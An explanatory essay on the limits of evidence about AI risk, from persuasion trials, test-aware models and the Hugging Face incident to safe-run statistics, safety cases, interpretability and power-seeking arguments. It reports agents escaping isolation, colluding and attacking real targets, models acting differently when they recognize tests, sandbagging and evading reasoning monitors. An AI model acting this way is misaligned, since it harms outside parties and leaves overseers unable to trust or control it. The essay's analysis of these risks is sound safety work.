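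The researchers also used random assignment to study why the AI was more persuasive. When they limited it to the debaters' message length and writing speed, its advantage disappeared. The unrestricted models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the restricted ones about 12. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did.

These results are precise, but they are only indirect evidence about elections. The participants were paid to chat with strangers for about 14 minutes. Five to ten months later, the effect of AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of the human persuaders was no longer detectable.

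### Models that recognize a test

Researchers can put a model in the same simulated situation many times and count how often it breaks the rules. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, reported such a study of OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra. In the simulations, Astra carried out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which tamper with software that other people rely on, more often than OpenAI's earlier models did.

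OpenAI's own simulations seem to suggest the opposite. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the security company Socket, reports that Astra committed 34 serious violations in 54,218 simulated tasks, compared with 73 by its predecessor. Both findings can be correct, because a model may behave better in most situations and worse in one. Neither gives the rate of violations in real use, which depends on how often each situation arises.

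How well a test can stand in for a trial also depends on whether a model behaves the same way when it recognizes that it is being tested. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that studies deception by AI, published tests of a method for training models not to deceive people. In one model, covert actions such as withholding relevant information fell from 13 percent of cases to 0.4 percent. But the trained models' written reasoning also mentioned more often that they were probably being tested. When the researchers edited this reasoning to strengthen or weaken the suggestion of a test, the models took fewer covert actions when the suggestion was stronger. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the models recognizing tests.

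Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 percent of the situations it thinks are real, and never when it recognizes a test. If it recognizes 80 percent of tests, evaluators will see violations in 2 percent of all tests. If the next version recognizes 95 percent, they will see violations in only 0.5 percent. The model will appear four times safer, although it still breaks the rule in 10 percent of real situations.

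A model that recognizes a test could also behave worse, if it attacks a target because it thinks the target is imaginary. Testers therefore can't correct for recognition by adding a safety margin in one direction. Running more simulations won't solve the problem either, because every run is still a simulation, and reweighting a medical trial likewise can't correct for a condition that everyone in it shares. Testers can make simulations more realistic, but models may get better at noticing the remaining clues. In April 2026 AISI described an agent (an AI program that carries out tasks by itself) that identified the organization testing it and one of the human operators, despite the testers' precautions.

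OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* acknowledges that observing no failures in a model does not show that it is reliable in other settings.

### What the Hugging Face incident establishes

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although they were supposed to be isolated from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

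In medical terms this is a case report, which describes an event without a comparison group. A single case can refute a claim that something is impossible. This one showed that agents could get past the barriers around a test, cooperate without permission and attack a real company. It also gave engineers specific faults to fix. OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks to strengthen isolation, monitoring and the training meant to keep models within their limits.

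The incident can't show how often such attacks happen, because nobody has counted the comparable tests that ended without one. It also can't show that agents would do the same while booking travel or writing software for a customer, since OpenAI had set these agents a hacking task. Investigators can reconstruct what the agents did, but they can't tell which part of the training was responsible without changing that part and repeating the test.

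AISI's technical report on a second incident that month gives a rough denominator. In the passage quoted by Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, AISI counted 19 unauthorized actions on the live internet in 122 attempts at two hacking challenges. Some targeted real people, though AISI knew of no resulting harm and was uncertain how far the model realized the people were real. AISI described the behavior as "possible, sustained, and new", which is about as much as a case report can support.

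Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes this incident as one of a growing number of disclosures. Bradford Hill would have counted the agreement between different testers as support for a common cause. But all these cases occurred during hacking tests, and testers may have found more of them because they had started looking.

### How many safe runs are enough?

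If a harm has never occurred, a record of safe runs can still put an upper limit on how likely it is. Suppose each run has the same probability p of ending in disaster, and the runs are independent. The chance of n safe runs in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a perfect record would have only a 5 percent chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3

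When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. After 300 safe runs, the probability of disaster could still be as high as 1 percent. Casper and colleagues gave the example of Challenger, which had nine safe flights before its last. The rule is only approximate for so few flights, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 28 percent. Including the other space shuttles raises the number of earlier flights to 24 and lowers the bound to 12 percent.

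Testers need 3 million safe runs to get the bound down to one in a million. That would be impractical for a spacecraft, but a thousand copies of a model could finish in three weeks if each run takes ten minutes. Even then, a model that handles 100 million tasks a day could cause 100 disasters a day without exceeding the bound.

The assumption that the runs are independent is harder to satisfy. Suppose testers run a model 1,000 times in each of 3,000 situations. If it always behaves the same way in a given situation, they have 3,000 independent tests, not 3 million, and the bound is one in a thousand. Failures can also spread from one copy to another. The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face had been exchanging messages, so counting them as 700 separate failures would be misleading.

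The probability also has to stay the same. Developers update their models, connect them to new tools and give them to new users, so a record from last month's version may be a poor guide to this month's. Criminals do not choose their requests at random. If one request in a billion gets past a model's safeguards, random testing will probably miss it, but a criminal who finds it can use it repeatedly.

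Finally, testers can't let a model cause a real catastrophe, so each test must be a simulation or stop at an early warning sign. If there is a 1 percent chance that the model behaves well only in tests, no number of passed tests can remove that chance. Flawed trials of homeopathy had the same limitation.

### Fault trees and safety cases

Engineers can estimate the risk of an accident that has never happened by using a fault tree, in which they work backward from the accident to the combinations of failures that could cause it and estimate the probability of each. Suppose a reactor core melts only if the main cooling system and the backup both fail, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance of both is 1 in a million. But if there is also a 1 in 10,000 chance of a flood that would disable both, the total risk is about 1 in 10,000,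 or about a hundred times higher.

In 1975 a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission used this method to estimate the risk of a core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. By 2011 the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and five cores had melted, or about one every 2,900 reactor-years. The comparison is rough because many of these reactors had different designs. But three of the five melted at Fukushima, where one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators.

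Fault trees are useful for the equipment around an AI model, such as network barriers and monitoring software, but much less so for the model itself. Engineers can test a thousand pumps to learn how often they fail, but when a model ignores an instruction, there is no separate part whose failure rate they could look up.

Aviation regulators faced a similar difficulty with software. They generally require a catastrophic failure of an airliner's systems to be rarer than one in a billion flight hours, which would take 3 billion safe hours to demonstrate by testing. In 1993 the NASA researchers Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued that testing could not establish such reliability for software. Regulators instead check how companies write, review and test it, much as Casper and colleagues want governments to do with AI. This has generally worked well, but it depends on sound assumptions. When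 Boeing assessed a new flight control system for the 737 MAX, it assumed that pilots would quickly correct the system if it activated by mistake. That assumption proved wrong in two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people.

A safety case, as AISI uses the term, is an organized argument that developers can safely train or use a system in one setting. It combines several kinds of evidence. A developer might claim that its agents will not attack outside computers during a test, and support this with three narrower claims: the agents can't reach the internet, monitors would stop them if they did, and they are unlikely to try. Critics can then examine the evidence for each claim and ask whether one fault could defeat all three. The Hugging Face incident would have refuted the claim that the agents can't reach the internet.

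The simplest safety case is that a model isn't capable of causing the harm. In November 2024 AISI published a template for making this argument about cyberattacks. By the spring of 2026, two models had completed one of AISI's simulated multi-step attacks, so their developers could no longer rely on this argument. They now have the harder task of showing that a capable model won't attack or that safeguards would contain it.

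Skeptics object that the person who writes a safety case usually wants to reach a particular conclusion. In 2006 a Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan and 14 people died. Its safety case had been completed the year before. An official review found that the people who wrote it had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe, and had missed the danger that destroyed it. An independent reviewer with access to the evidence can reduce this bias, but AI reviewers have very few accidents and near misses to learn from, while nuclear and aviation engineers have decades of them.

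### Looking inside the model

If researchers could see why a model behaves as it does, they would not have to rely on its behavior in tests. They can already record every number inside a model as it runs, but working out what the numbers mean is difficult.

In 2025 Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, and the team that could only talk to it failed. But some of the successful teams found important clues in the training data, so the result is only partly evidence for studying internals. A goal that researchers plant may also be easier to find than one that develops by accident.

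AISI set a harder problem later that year. One team trained some models to hide their abilities by performing badly on purpose, and another used ten methods to try to identify those models. The second team could not identify them reliably, although examining the models' internals seemed more promising than examining only their answers.

Researchers can also examine a model's internals to investigate whether it recognizes tests, which is an advantage over watching its behavior alone. In 2025 tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal patterns linked to recognizing a test, and the model misbehaved somewhat more often. But researchers can explain only fragments of what a large model does, so few claims that a model is safe would meet Howick's requirement that no step be missing. A detector may also miss a danger that works through patterns nobody has identified.

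Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text is easier to read than their internal numbers. It may become less reliable as evidence, because OpenAI found that models like Astra could evade software that monitors their reasoning, mostly when testers told them to.

### Arguments from theory

The most general argument for an AI catastrophe does not depend on any particular model. A system will usually be more likely to achieve its goal, whatever that is, if it has more resources and nobody switches it off. A capable system with the wrong goal might therefore try to gain power and resist correction, even if nobody designed it to. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this mathematically, showing that in certain simple environments, the best strategy for most possible goals keeps more options open.

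Skeptics reply that the proof applies to perfect strategies for goals drawn at random from all possible goals. Developers do not choose goals at random, and training does not produce perfect strategies. The theorem makes the danger more plausible, but it does not show that a system built with present methods would behave this way.

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith broke the argument into six steps in 2021 and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones had occurred. By 2070, it would become possible to build AI that plans and acts strategically (65 percent), and there would be strong incentives to do so (80 percent). It would be much harder to build systems that do not seek power than ones that do but still look attractive to use (40 percent). Some systems would seek power in very damaging ways (65 percent), this would grow until humanity lost control (40 percent), and the result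 would be an existential catastrophe (95 percent). The product is:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05

Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate from 5 percent to more than 10 percent. Small disagreements about the steps can greatly change the total. If every figure were a fifth lower, the total would be about 1.3 percent, and if every figure were a fifth higher, with the last capped at 100 percent, it would be about 13 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to each step, since no record of similar cases supports the numbers. Multiplying the steps can also make the total too low, because it leaves out catastrophes that happen in other ways.

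The list of steps is still useful because researchers can test some of them, as chemists tested parts of the ozone theory. The Hugging Face incident is some evidence that agents will break rules to do better at a task. A skeptic can answer that OpenAI had asked the agents to hack and they did so too broadly, which is different from seeking power. Tests could help separate these explanations, for example by checking whether agents given ordinary office tasks try to avoid being switched off or copy themselves to other computers. AISI already has tests for whether a model can copy itself, but a model that can may never do so.
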